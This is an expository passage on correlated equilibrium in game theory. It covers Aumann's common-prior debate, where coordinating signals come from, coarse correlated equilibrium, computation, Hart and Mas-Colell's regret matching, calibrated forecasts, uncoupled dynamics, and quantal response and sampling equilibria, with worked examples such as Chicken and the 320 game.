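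Each player in this argument takes a definite action for a reason instead of randomising, and the probabilities describe what the other players don't know. People who doubt that humans can randomise find this the theory's most attractive feature. In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, a driver has no direct reason to swerve exactly two times in three. With the bag of balls, the mix in the bag sets the proportions, and each driver loses something by ignoring the signal.

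The proportions don't have to be exact, either. In Chicken, the inequalities require only that (Top, Left) be at most twice as likely as each of the two outcomes in which only one driver swerves, and that a crash be at most half as likely as each of them. Both drivers would therefore still have reason to obey a mediator who drew the three safe outcomes with probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 per cent.

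The players still have to reason about each other, though. Aumann's assumption that everyone is rational in every state amounts to common knowledge of rationality. In a two-player game, every action played in a correlated equilibrium is a best response to some belief about the other player's equilibrium actions, so it is rationalizable. The only rationalizable claim in the traveler's dilemma is 180, so both players claiming 180 is also the only correlated equilibrium. Correlated equilibrium therefore describes people who can't reason their way down to 180 no better than Nash equilibrium does.

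### Whether rational people share a prior

Aumann described the common prior as the only part of his model that did not follow automatically from the Bayesian approach, in which people assign probabilities to everything they are uncertain about. He defended it by contrasting probabilities with tastes. People ask experts for probabilities and criticise one another for wishful thinking, but nobody asks an expert what their own tastes should be. People with different information can reasonably disagree, but in his view people who have always had the same information have no rational basis to disagree.

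The theorem depends heavily on this assumption, as Aumann showed with a zero-sum game. The table gives the amount that Column pays to Row:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Minimax play is Top and Left, and Row wins 1. Suppose instead that Row always plays Middle or Bottom and Column always plays Centre or Right. Row believes that the payoff will be 9 with probability 2/3, whether Row plays Middle or Bottom, and Column believes that it will be −9 with probability 2/3. Row expects 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3, compared with 2 from Top. Column also expects 3, compared with 2 from Left. Both are rational, and this can be common knowledge, yet each expects to win a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Aumann noted that if priors can differ, rationality rules out very little.

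Many economists defend the common prior assumption on practical grounds. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, cites a 1995 article by Stephen Morris for the view that most justifications are of this kind. One is that without a common prior, a theorist could explain anything by picking suitable beliefs. Hédoin replies that theorists already let preferences differ between people, which gives them just as much freedom.

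Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, raised a deeper objection by asking what the prior represents. It might be what the players believed at some earlier time, before they received their information. But the Bayesian view gives no reason why they should have agreed then, and they would have had to assign probabilities to their own future choices. Alternatively, the states might only describe what the players now believe about one another. In that case there was no earlier time at which they held the prior, and it is unclear what sharing one would mean.

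In a reply the same year, Aumann argued that the earlier stage could be hypothetical. If people with the same information have the same probabilities, and they update those probabilities by Bayes' rule, then they have a common prior. Hédoin calls this tautological, since the first condition restates the disputed assumption, and gives sports bettors as an example of people who have the same information and still disagree. The criticism seems right, because Aumann's reply clarifies the assumption but gives a doubter no new reason to accept it.

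Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, explained more directly what the assumption means by restating it in terms of the players' present beliefs. Roughly, people have a common prior if they have no disagreement that is common knowledge. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, gives an example of such a disagreement. An asset is worth either 1 or 2. Its owner thinks the lower value has probability 2/3, a potential buyer thinks it has probability 1/3, and neither has any private information. The owner values the asset at 4/3 and the buyer values it at 5/3, so both would be glad to trade at 3/2. If all this is common knowledge, they can't have a common prior.

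Lipman then proved a result that makes Aumann's theorem hard to apply to people of limited ability. Whatever players believe up to any given finite layer of belief about belief, a common prior could have produced those beliefs, provided that the players agree about which states are possible. The proof replaces the difference in priors with a difference in information, and it moves the inconsistency into states that the players could reach only through more than the given number of layers. The two optimists in the zero-sum game could therefore share a prior, both be rational, and know this through a hundred layers, without either of them ever playing their part of the only correlated equilibrium, because the theorem requires true common knowledge.

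Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, took another route to the common prior. They assumed that the players, as a group, don't let an outsider take their money at no risk. Aumann's zero-sum game shows how an outsider could do so. A Row player who chooses Middle over Top should be willing to give the outsider whatever Top would have paid in return for whatever Middle pays. The outsider offers Row this swap for either Middle or Bottom, and offers Column a similar one, in which Column gives up what Left would have paid. Both accept, since each expects to receive 3 and give up 2. The outsider then pays 9 to one player, collects 9 from the other, and collects a further 2 from each, for a profit of 4 in all four outcomes.

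Nau and McCardle proved that an outcome is safe from schemes that guarantee the players a combined loss if and only if it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. Players who avoid these losses act as if they had a common prior, even if they have never thought about one or worked out exact probabilities. This makes the result appealing for boundedly rational players, but the principle of avoiding sure losses is more convincing for one person than for a group. Two gamblers who back opposite teams with the same bookmaker can be sure of losing the commission between them, yet each may still be happy with the bet.

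### Where the signals come from

Even if we accept the theorem, we need to know what could make the players' actions depend on one another. The simplest answer is a mediator or a traffic light, and experimenters have tested whether people follow such recommendations. Aumann considered a broader range of sources. In one example, a third player chooses among three options. The middle one pays all three players 2 if the other two play (Top, Left) or (Bottom, Right), and nothing otherwise. Each of the other options is a guess at which of those two pairs they will play, and pays the third player 3 if the guess is correct. No Nash equilibrium gives anybody more than 1. But if the first two players choose between the pairs with equal probability, unseen by the third, the third expects only 1.5 from guessing, takes the middle option, and everyone gets 2.

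The first two don't have to conspire. Aumann suggested that the third player might know that they went to the same business school, and so expect them to think alike, without knowing what the school teaches. Talking would also be enough. Nau and McCardle point out that the third player can announce the middle option and leave the other two to decide the rest in private. This works as long as the third player gives each pair a probability of at least one third. They add that players will usually have been able to communicate, since otherwise they could hardly have common knowledge of the game and of each other's rationality. That is plausible for colleagues or rival firms, but much less so for strangers who meet once.

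The timing of the signals can also matter. In an example of Roger Myerson's that Forges and Ray discuss, player 1 can stop the game, which pays both players 3. If player 1 goes on, both players choose an action. If they coordinate, one gets 7 and the other gets 2, depending on which actions they coordinate on, and if they don't, both get nothing. If they see a coin toss after player 1 has gone on, they can use it to decide who gets the 7, and each expects 4.5. If they see the toss before the game starts, player 1 will stop whenever it favours player 2, and player 2 can't expect more than 3. An analyst therefore has to know when the players will see the toss to predict what they will do.

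An analyst usually knows the payoffs but not what the players have seen, heard or learned at school. The linear inequalities for correlated equilibrium cover every possible device at once, so the analyst doesn't have to guess which one is in use. This is a reason to keep the concept even though a correlated equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of a larger game, with the device added to the rules. A defender of Nash equilibrium might still object that no new concept is needed. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) addresses the same kind of objection to a different concept, in which one player commits to a mixture in advance. Conitzer's answer is that the larger game can hide useful structure and make the solution harder to compute.

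### Games in which correlation makes no difference

In the 320 game, the four inequalities that define a correlated equilibrium are:

- p(Top, Right) ≤ 7 × p(Top, Left), so that Row will play Top
- p(Top, Left) ≤ p(Bottom, Left), so that Column will play Left
- 7 × p(Bottom, Left) ≤ p(Bottom, Right), so that Row will play Bottom
- p(Bottom, Right) ≤ p(Top, Right), so that Column will play Right

Together the inequalities form a chain that begins and ends with p(Top, Right), so they must all be equalities. The Nash equilibrium is therefore the only correlated equilibrium, and no mediator could get rational players with a common prior to play anything else.

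The same is true of any two-player zero-sum game with a unique equilibrium. Suppose the value of the game to Row is v. After any signal, Row can switch to a minimax strategy and expect at least v, so following the signal must also give at least v. Column can likewise hold Row's average payoff to v. Row must therefore expect exactly v after every signal, and no other action can give more. Column's mixture, conditional on Row's signal, is then a minimax strategy. Only one such strategy exists, so Row learns nothing from the signal about what Column will do. In matching pennies, or in a tennis match analysed point by point, the two concepts predict the same proportions and the same unpredictability. Evidence that people over-alternate in such games counts equally against both.

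Correlation doesn't help in some other games either. In 1978 Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial identified a wider class, which they called strategically zero-sum games, where no correlated equilibrium improves on the Nash payoffs. In 1996 Liu proved that the Nash equilibrium is the only correlated equilibrium in Cournot's model of competing producers with linear demand and constant marginal costs. Abraham Neyman extended this result to a large class of games in 1997.

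### Committing before the draw

Moulin and Vial responded with a weaker concept, now known as coarse correlated equilibrium, under which no player gains by committing to one fixed action before seeing their drawn action. Forges and Ray present their example:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Middle | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

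Top always pays Row more than Bottom, and Left always pays Column more than Centre. Once Bottom and Centre are eliminated, Top pays Row more than Middle, and Left pays Column more than Right. (Top, Left) is therefore the only correlated equilibrium, and it pays each player 3.

A device that picks (Top, Left), (Middle, Centre) or (Bottom, Right) with equal probability fails as a source of private recommendations. A Row player told to play Bottom knows that Column has been told to play Right, and would get 4 from Top instead of 2. But if each player must decide in advance whether to let the device choose for them, both accept. If Column accepts, Row's expected payoff is (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4 from accepting and only 8/3 from Top or Middle, the best fixed actions. The same figures apply to Column.

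Coarse correlated equilibrium requires that players have some way to bind themselves, because each will sometimes regret the result. That makes it harder to justify as a description of free choices in a single game. When each player has only two actions, it is equivalent to correlated equilibrium, because committing to Top differs from following the device only when the device picks Bottom.

### The price of a larger set

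Correlated equilibrium often gives a less precise prediction than Nash equilibrium. Chicken has three Nash equilibria but infinitely many correlated ones. The correlated equilibrium with the highest combined payoff puts probability 1/2 on both drivers swerving and 1/4 on each outcome in which only one swerves, for an average payoff of 5.25 per driver. The one with the lowest puts 2/5 on each outcome in which only one swerves and 1/5 on a crash, for an average of 3.6 per driver, which is less than in any Nash equilibrium. There, a driver who receives the signal to drive on is indifferent about obeying, because the other driver will swerve only two times in three. Correlation can thus help or harm the drivers, and the theory alone doesn't predict which of these equilibria they will reach.

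The size of the set of correlated equilibria is an advantage for somebody who wants to improve the outcome. The set is a solid with flat faces, and a goal such as the highest total payoff is best achieved at one of its corners. If a Nash equilibrium isn't at a corner, then for almost every such goal some correlated equilibrium does better. *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) proves that, leaving aside equilibria that a tiny change in payoffs would destroy, a Nash equilibrium is at a corner if and only if at most two players randomise.

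In the simplest case, n players have two actions each. The definition of correlated equilibrium imposes at most 2n inequalities, so by a standard result in linear programming, a corner of the set of correlated equilibria can give positive probability to at most 2n + 1 outcomes. In a Nash equilibrium where everybody mixes, all 2ⁿ outcomes have positive probability. With three players, that is eight outcomes, but a corner allows at most seven, so the equilibrium can't be a corner. The general proof has to deal with players who mix over different numbers of actions.

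Rudov and colleagues also showed that in almost all games, if three or more players randomise in a Nash equilibrium, some correlated equilibrium has a strictly higher total payoff. Sometimes this is another Nash equilibrium with less randomness. More players must randomise to guarantee an improvement for every player, but the number required grows only with the logarithm of the total number of players. Their examples of games that can require a lot of mixing include costly voting, contributions to a public good and price competition among firms whose customers have to search. In these settings Nash equilibrium is weak advice for a group that can communicate, although the theorem doesn't show that such a group will find anything better.

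In a two-player game, being at a corner of the set of correlated equilibria is a much weaker argument for a Nash equilibrium than it sounds. The mixed equilibrium of Chicken is at a corner because, of all the correlated equilibria, it makes the drivers most likely to do the same thing, which includes both driving straight and crashing. Both drivers would still prefer the correlated equilibrium in which a ball drawn from a bag determines what each is privately told to do.

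### Computing a correlated equilibrium

Finding a correlated equilibrium of a two-player game is a linear program, like finding a minimax strategy, so a computer can do it quickly without guessing which actions the players use. If each player has 20 actions, the program has 400 unknown probabilities and 760 inequalities from the definition. It can also pick out the best equilibrium, such as the one with the highest total payoff. For Nash equilibrium, even deciding whether any equilibrium has a total payoff above a given level is NP-complete. Conitzer explains that a fast method for this would also solve every other problem in NP quickly, and computer scientists generally give up on finding such a method.

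Correlated equilibrium even has a simpler existence proof, which Nau and McCardle gave without using Brouwer's theorem. Suppose their observer has fixed the stakes of all the swaps in advance. Each player can start from any mixture and keep moving probability from one action to another, in proportion to the stake on that swap, until the flow into every action equals the flow out. A player using the resulting mixture breaks even with the observer on average, whatever the others do. The observer therefore can't win in every outcome, so at least one outcome is safe, and by Nau and McCardle's main theorem it belongs to a correlated equilibrium.

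With many players, even the linear program becomes unmanageable, because 50 players with two actions each have about a quadrillion possible outcomes. In practice, large games usually have a more compact description, for example when each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours. Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden showed in 2008 that a computer can find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time for most known types of such games. They built on a proof by Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler that is similar to Nau and McCardle's. Finding the best correlated equilibrium is still NP-hard in many of these games, so a mediator with many clients may have to settle for whichever equilibrium the algorithm finds.

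The presumed hardness of PPAD is an obstacle to learning Nash equilibria quickly, but not correlated equilibria. People who adjust their play in response to regret can approach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator.

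## How simple learning rules lead to correlated play

Aumann's argument for correlated equilibrium needs players who reason well about one another, and the traffic-light version needs somebody to install the light. A third argument needs neither. Players who adjust their behaviour after seeing what they could have earned will drift towards correlated equilibrium, even if none of them has heard of it. Hart and Mas-Colell (2012) point out in *Simple Adaptive Strategies* that equilibrium concepts are static. They describe situations that players won't leave but explain little about how players get there, which is most of the problem for people of limited ability.

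### Regret matching

In 2000 the game theorist Sergiu Hart and the economist Andreu Mas-Colell published a rule that they called regret matching. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, define a player's regret for replacing action j by action k as follows. Take all the past rounds in which the player chose j, and ask how much more k would have paid in those rounds if everyone else had acted as they did. Spread over all t rounds so far, that is

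D(j, k) = (1/t) × Σ [payoff from k − payoff from j],

where the sum runs over the rounds in which the player chose j. A negative total counts as no regret.

Suppose the player's last action was j. In the next round, the player switches to each other action k with probability D(j, k)/μ if D(j, k) is positive, and with probability zero otherwise. With the remaining probability, the player repeats j. The number μ is fixed and large enough that there is always some chance of repeating j. The player may switch to any action that would have done better than j, and is more likely to switch to one with a larger regret, whereas fictitious play always picks a best reply.

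*If every player follows this rule, then with probability one the frequencies with which they play each combination of actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria.*

To see the connection, write z(j, k) for the share of past rounds in which Row played j and Column played k. Row's regret for replacing j by r is

D(j, r) = Σₖ z(j, k) × [u(r, k) − u(j, k)].

This is the expression that defines correlated equilibrium, with its sign reversed and past frequencies in place of the mediator's probabilities. So the record of play is a correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has positive regret.

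A player with three actions has to keep six running totals, know their own payoffs and see what the others did, but doesn't need to know anybody else's payoffs. In Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, players need to know only their own actions and the payoffs they have received. They use the rounds in which they played k to estimate the payoff it would have given in other rounds.

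### A game with a cycle

Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2022), in *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, studied the rule in a game based on one by Moulin and Vial:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 100, 200 | 200, 100 |
| Middle | 200, 100 | 0, 0 | 100, 200 |
| Bottom | 100, 200 | 200, 100 | 0, 0 |

The players compete over who gets 200, but both want to avoid the diagonal. In the only Nash equilibrium, each plays every action a third of the time, so they land on the diagonal in a third of rounds and average 100 each. A mediator who gave each of the other six cells probability 1/6 would raise both averages to 150.

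Both players would follow their recommendations. If Row hears "Top", Column is equally likely to have heard "Centre" or "Right". Row's expected payoff is (100 + 200)/2 = 150 from Top, (200 + 0)/2 = 100 from Bottom and (0 + 100)/2 = 50 from Middle. The other recommendations work the same way. The game is therefore outside the class defined in Moulin and Vial (1978), *Strategically zero-sum games*.

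Without a mediator, players who take turns best-responding cycle through the same six cells and never reach the diagonal. From (Top, Centre), Row switches to Bottom, Column to Left, Row to Middle, Column to Right, Row to Top, and Column back to Centre.

### A few rounds by hand

If μ is 600 (any value above 400 works in this game) and play starts at (Top, Centre), Row gets 100 and Column gets 200. Bottom would have given Row 200, so Row's regret is 100, and Row switches to Bottom with probability 100/600 = 1/6. Middle would have given Row 0, so Row won't switch to it. Column is already playing the best reply, so Column doesn't switch.

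Suppose Row repeats Top in round 2 and switches to Bottom in round 3. Column then gets 100 from Centre and would get 200 from Left. But Column's regret counts every round spent at Centre, and in the first two Left would have given 0 instead of 200. After round 3 the total is −200 − 200 + 100 = −300, so Column stays at Centre. Each further round adds 100, and the total first becomes positive after round 7. The average regret is then 100/7, or about 14, and Column switches to Left with a probability of about 2 per cent.

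If each player switched at the first opportunity from then on, play would go like this:

| Rounds | Actions | Payoffs | Player who comes to regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Top, Centre | 100, 200 | Row |
| 3–7 | Bottom, Centre | 200, 100 | Column |
| 8–18 | Bottom, Left | 100, 200 | Row |
| 19–41 | Middle, Left | 200, 100 | Column |
| 42–88 | Middle, Right | 100, 200 | Row |

Each stay after the first lasts one round more than twice as long as the one before. The player getting 100 would gain 100 a round by switching, but the same switch would have lost the player 200 a round in the previous cell, so the player switches only once the current stay is more than twice as long as the previous one.

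### What converges, and how slowly

By the same arithmetic, a distribution that avoids the diagonal is a correlated equilibrium exactly when no cell has more than twice the probability of the cell before it in the cycle. Equal shares meet this condition, and so do shares that double at each step, from 1/63 on the first cell to 32/63 on the last. Regret matching tends to produce the doubling pattern. By the end of each long stay in a cell, that cell accounts for about half of all the rounds so far. One player has then averaged about 167 and the other about 133, and they swap places with every switch. Their combined average is close to 300, against 200 in the Nash equilibrium, but neither player's average settles down.

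This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees convergence to the set of correlated equilibria but not to a particular point in it. Hart and Mas-Colell note that the frequencies either converge to a Nash equilibrium in which players don't randomise or keep leaving the set. If they stayed inside it, no player would have any regret, so nobody would switch, and the players would repeat one pair of actions forever.

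Friedman and colleagues simulated 500 pairs of regret matchers for 500 rounds each. Across all pairs, each off-diagonal cell took roughly 15 to 18 per cent of the rounds and each diagonal cell less than 1 per cent, very close to the mediator's equal shares. Within a single pair, however, the two most common cells typically took between 70 and 95 per cent of the rounds, compared with 33 per cent under equal shares. In one run of 20,000 rounds, using a close variant of the same regret measure, the players stayed at (Middle, Right) from about round 2,000 to round 4,500, then at (Top, Right) until about round 10,000, and were still at (Top, Centre) when the run ended. Friedman and colleagues call this convergence "glacial". At four seconds a round, the fastest pace their human subjects faced, 20,000 rounds would take 22 hours.

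The simulated pairs also showed no particular tendency to reach equilibria in which both players do well. In a version of Chicken, one driver swerved and the other drove on in 96 per cent of rounds, usually with the roles fixed. This outcome is an ordinary Nash equilibrium as well as a correlated one, and it gives one player three times as much as the other. So a theorist who recommends correlated equilibrium because both drivers can do well in it can't cite regret matching as the reason to expect that outcome.

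### How much randomness the rule needs

Under regret matching, players switch with certain probabilities, which looks awkward for a theory meant to suit people who randomise badly. Some randomness is essential. Suppose two drivers can each keep left or right, and start on different sides. If both always switched when they felt regret, they would switch at the same time and stay mismatched forever. Because each has some chance of staying put, sooner or later only one of them moves, and they end up on the same side.

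The players need little skill, though. The theorem holds for every sufficiently large μ, so players can be more or less sluggish. If they also choose at random now and then, the frequencies still end up close to the set of correlated equilibria. *Adaptive Heuristics* (Hart, 2005) extends the result to a large class of rules based on regret. The players do need to avoid hesitating in step with one another, but that is much easier than producing a patternless sequence, and nobody has to hit an exact proportion such as one in eight.

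An opponent who knew that a player was using the simple rule could still exploit it and keep the player's regrets positive. Hart and Mas-Colell also give a version that is safe against any opponent. Before each round, the player finds a mixture of actions that the switching probabilities would leave unchanged, as in Nau and McCardle's existence proof, with regrets serving as the stakes. Under this mixture, the products of each regret and its expected change add up to zero whatever the opponent does. The sum of the squared total regrets then grows by no more than a fixed amount per round on average, so total regret grows like √t and regret per round shrinks like 1/√t. This version requires the player to solve a set of simultaneous equations in every round, and Hart and Mas-Colell preferred the simple rule as a description of unsophisticated behaviour.

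Regret also ignores how a player's actions affect what the others do later, so two regret matchers in a prisoner's dilemma end up defecting almost all the time. People who think about how an opponent will respond may do better, but the theorem doesn't apply to them.

### Calibrated forecasts

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra had already found another route to correlated equilibrium, in which players forecast each other's actions. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. In their *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (1997), each player forecasts the probabilities of the other's actions and plays a best response to the forecast. If both players' forecasts are calibrated in the long run, and each player breaks ties between best responses in a fixed way, the frequencies of play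 converge to the set of correlated equilibria.

The proof starts with the rounds in which Row played Top. In each of them, Top was a best response to Row's forecast. Expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities, so Top is also a best response to the average of those forecasts. Because the forecasts are calibrated, that average matches what Column actually did in those rounds. Top was therefore a best response to Column's average play in those rounds, which is the condition for a correlated equilibrium.

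The way players break ties can correlate their play. In matching pennies, suppose that both players always forecast 50–50, which leaves them indifferent, and that both play tails in odd rounds and heads in even ones. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the pennies match every time, and the loser could win every round by playing the opposite side.

Players using fictitious play also make forecasts, but their forecasts aren't calibrated. In Shapley's game, fictitious play cycles through six cells in ever longer runs. Foster and Vohra show that the only correlated equilibrium on those cells gives each cell probability 1/6, and that fictitious play never gets close to this distribution.

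No deterministic forecasting method is calibrated against every sequence, because the weather might be wet whenever the method gives rain less than an even chance and dry otherwise. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated against any sequence, even one chosen by an opponent who is trying to prevent it. Their method treats each forecast on a fine grid as an action, scores each one by its squared error, and keeps the regrets small. This is a much less plausible description of what ordinary people do than regret matching. Calibration also doesn't narrow the prediction beyond the set of correlated equilibria, since in almost every game each correlated equilibrium is the limit of some calibrated rule.

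### A weaker kind of regret

A player could instead track only whether playing one fixed action in every round would have earned more overall. In 1957 James Hannan found a procedure that eventually removes this kind of regret whatever the other players do. Hart and Mas-Colell give an easy procedure, in which the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its overall regret. A player with 10 actions then needs 10 running totals instead of 90.

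If nobody has overall regret, no player would have gained by committing to one action throughout. This is the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium, and it can hold even when a player keeps using a dominated action. In the Moulin and Vial game from the last section, two players who cycled through (Top, Left), (Middle, Centre) and (Bottom, Right) would have no overall regret, although Row would play Bottom every third round and Top always gives Row a higher payoff. Regret matching would detect the mistake because it measures regret separately over the rounds in which Row played Bottom.

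### Why the same approach fails for Nash equilibrium

Regret matching is uncoupled, Hart and Mas-Colell's term for procedures in which players adjust without using one another's payoffs. Most everyday learning is uncoupled too, since we usually see what other people do more easily than what they want. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) considers procedures in which each player's mixture changes smoothly, in a way that depends only on everyone's current mixtures and that player's own payoffs. It proves that no such procedure is sure to converge to Nash equilibrium, even in families of games with just one equilibrium each.

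The obstacle is that a player's equilibrium mixture depends on other players' payoffs, as the 320 game illustrated. One of Hart and Mas-Colell's examples has three players in a circle, each of whom has two actions and wants to differ from the next player. In equilibrium, all three play each action half the time. A slight change in player 3's payoffs moves the equilibrium to one where player 1 plays the first action 51 per cent of the time and the others stay at 50. A procedure that works in the altered game must let player 1 stay at 51 when the others are at 50. Player 1 can't tell the two games apart, so the procedure must also let player 1 stay at 51 in the original game, where the equilibrium is 50.

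The same is true of players 2 and 3, so no player's adjustment corrects that player's own error. As a result, the rates at which small errors grow or shrink in different directions add up to zero. They can't all be negative, and in this game at least one is positive, so play that starts near the equilibrium moves away from it.

Aumann and Brandenburger showed that rational players who know their own payoffs and one another's choices are in equilibrium. Uncoupled players have the same information, but it isn't enough to lead them to equilibrium. Uncoupled procedures do converge in some types of game where players can infer the missing information. In a zero-sum game, for example, a player who knows their own payoffs also knows the opponent's.

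Hart and Mas-Colell joke about a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which coordination must come either from the equilibrium concept or from the way players reach it. In regret matching it comes from the history of play. Everyone responds to the same record, which coordinates their play as the traffic light does. The argument therefore applies to rivals, colleagues and neighbours who deal with each other repeatedly. It is much weaker for strangers who meet once, and for the large populations in Nash's mass-action argument, where two people who meet have no shared past to respond to.

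### Searching at random

The 2003 theorem concerns smooth adjustment without chance or memory, and later work found uncoupled rules that fall outside it. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, Foster and H. Peyton Young modelled players who hold a hypothesis about their opponents, test it against recent play and adopt a new one when it fails. Such players are close to Nash equilibrium most of the time, though they keep leaving it. In *Regret testing*, Foster and Young (2006) gave rules for two-player games that ignore both the opponent's payoffs and the opponent's actions. Players keep a mixed strategy for a long stretch, and if experiments show that another action would have done noticeably better, they draw a new strategy at random. Play in each period can come arbitrarily close to Nash equilibrium. Germano and Lugosi modified the procedure so that the mixed strategies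 converge to an equilibrium with probability one, in games with any number of players.

When a game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, players can find one with a very simple rule. Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that they need to remember only the last two rounds. Each player repeats their action if nobody changed action between those rounds and their own was a best reply, and otherwise chooses at random. Once nobody has changed action and everyone's action is a best reply, play stops changing.

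These results show that limited players could find a Nash equilibrium, but mostly by chance, which can take an extremely long time in a large game. Better rules can't fully solve the problem. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, presents a theorem by Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein about two players who each know only their own payoffs. In the worst case, the amount of information they must exchange to find even an approximate Nash equilibrium grows as a power of the number of actions. The theorem doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD, and it applies even to players with unlimited computing power. Players who learn about each other only by watching one action per round need correspondingly many rounds, whereas in zero-sum games the number of rounds that good learning rules need grows only with the logarithm of the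 number of actions.

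## The case for models of noisy or limited reasoning

Correlation cannot explain what people did in the 320 game. The game's only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, in which Row plays Top half the time, but 96 per cent of Goeree and Holt's Row subjects chose Top. Some theorists therefore think that Nash equilibrium fails for a reason other than its assumption that players choose independently. Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, split the concept into two assumptions, that players best respond to their beliefs and that their beliefs about one another are correct. Correlated equilibrium keeps both assumptions, while the models in this section drop one or both and keep the players' choices independent.

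### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, kept correct beliefs and gave up perfect choice. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often but not always, and everybody's beliefs allow for everybody's mistakes. The most common version uses the logit formula. If action j gives a player an expected payoff of u(j), then

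probability of j = exp(λu(j)) / Σₖ exp(λu(k)),

where the sum runs over all the player's actions. The number λ is the player's precision. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows the best action takes nearly all the probability. When there are two actions, the odds of choosing one over the other are e raised to the power of λ times the difference in their payoffs.

The expected payoffs depend on the other players' choice probabilities, which the same formula determines. An equilibrium is a set of probabilities that satisfies the formula for every player at once. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that one always exists. As the errors shrink to zero, logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria, and in almost every game this process selects one of them.

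To solve the 320 game, measure payoffs in units of 40 cents, so that the prize for (Top, Left) is 8, and set λ to 1. As before, p is the probability of Top and q the probability of Left. Top is worth 8q − 1 more than Bottom, and Left is worth 1 − 2p more than Right, so

- p = 1/(1 + e^(1 − 8q))
- q = 1/(1 + e^(2p − 1))

These equations can be solved by iteration, though not algebraically. If Column mixes evenly, Top is worth 3 units more to Row than Bottom, and Row plays it 95 per cent of the time. Column responds by playing Left 29 per cent of the time. Row then plays Top 79 per cent of the time, Column plays Left 36 per cent of the time, and the swings get smaller until Row plays Top 84 per cent of the time and Column plays Left about a third of the time. Top then pays Row 134 cents on average and Bottom pays 67, but Row still plays Bottom about one time in six. Column gets an average of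 74 cents from Right and 46 from Left.

Other values of λ give other predictions:

| Precision λ | Top (%) | Left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 77.3 | 43.2 |
| 1 | 84.3 | 33.5 |
| 2 | 81.8 | 21.9 |
| 5 | 67.9 | 14.4 |
| no limit | 50 | 12.5 |

Row's own prize now affects Row's behaviour. In the Nash equilibrium, Column reacts to the slightest disadvantage, so when Row's prize goes up, Column plays Left less often, until Row is indifferent again. A noisy Column reacts less sharply, because a wrong choice costs at most 40 cents. Column still shifts towards Right, but not enough to offset the bigger prize, so Row plays Top more often than Bottom.

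The predictions also depend on the stakes. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, point out that multiplying every payoff by some factor has the same effect as multiplying λ by that factor. If every payoff in the 320 game were five times as large, the prediction for players with the same λ would move from the third row of the table to the fifth. Multiplying all payoffs by the same factor doesn't change a Nash equilibrium.

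The noise need not come from mistakes. If the private extras in Harsanyi's purification of the 320 game range up to 40 cents either way instead of shrinking to zero, Row plays Top 80 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 20 per cent of the time. An observer who could not see the extras would think the players were making errors, although each always chose the best action. The resulting probabilities follow a rule that Robert Rosenthal proposed in 1989, in which the gap between the probabilities of two actions is proportional to the gap between their payoffs. Purification and quantal response are closely related, but Harsanyi studied what happens as the noise vanishes, while McKelvey and Palfrey estimated how much noise there is.

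### Learning from a few trials

Quantal response equilibrium still requires players to have accurate beliefs, since Row must in effect know that Column plays Left about a third of the time. Osborne and Rubinstein (1998), in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, considered people who know much less. A newcomer to a town might try each road to work once and stick with the quickest. The result depends partly on luck, since a baseball game may have blocked the best road that day. The newcomer then becomes part of the traffic that the next newcomer samples. An S(1) equilibrium is a steady state of this process, in which newcomers choose each action as often as the existing population does. An S(K) equilibrium is the same except that newcomers try each action K times and compare the total payoffs.

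In the 320 game, a Row newcomer tries Top once and Bottom once, each against a randomly chosen Column player. If the trial of Top meets Left, Top pays 320 and is bound to win. If it meets Right, Top pays 40. It then ties with Bottom if the trial of Bottom meets Left, and otherwise loses. With a coin toss to settle ties, this gives

p = q + q(1 − q)/2.

A Column newcomer prefers Left if both trials meet Bottom and Right if both meet Top. Otherwise the trials tie, so q = 1 − p. The solution is p = (√17 − 3)/2, or about 56 per cent, and q is about 44 per cent.

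Players who try each action once respond to the order of the payoffs but not their size, so the prediction would be the same if the prize were 81 cents or $1,000. With two trials of each action, size starts to matter, and the equilibrium moves to about 60 per cent Top and 35 per cent Left. Osborne and Rubinstein proved that if a sequence of S(K) equilibria converges as K, the number of trials of each action, grows, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. When a game has only one Nash equilibrium, the S(K) equilibria must approach it, so it is the prediction for players with unlimited experience.

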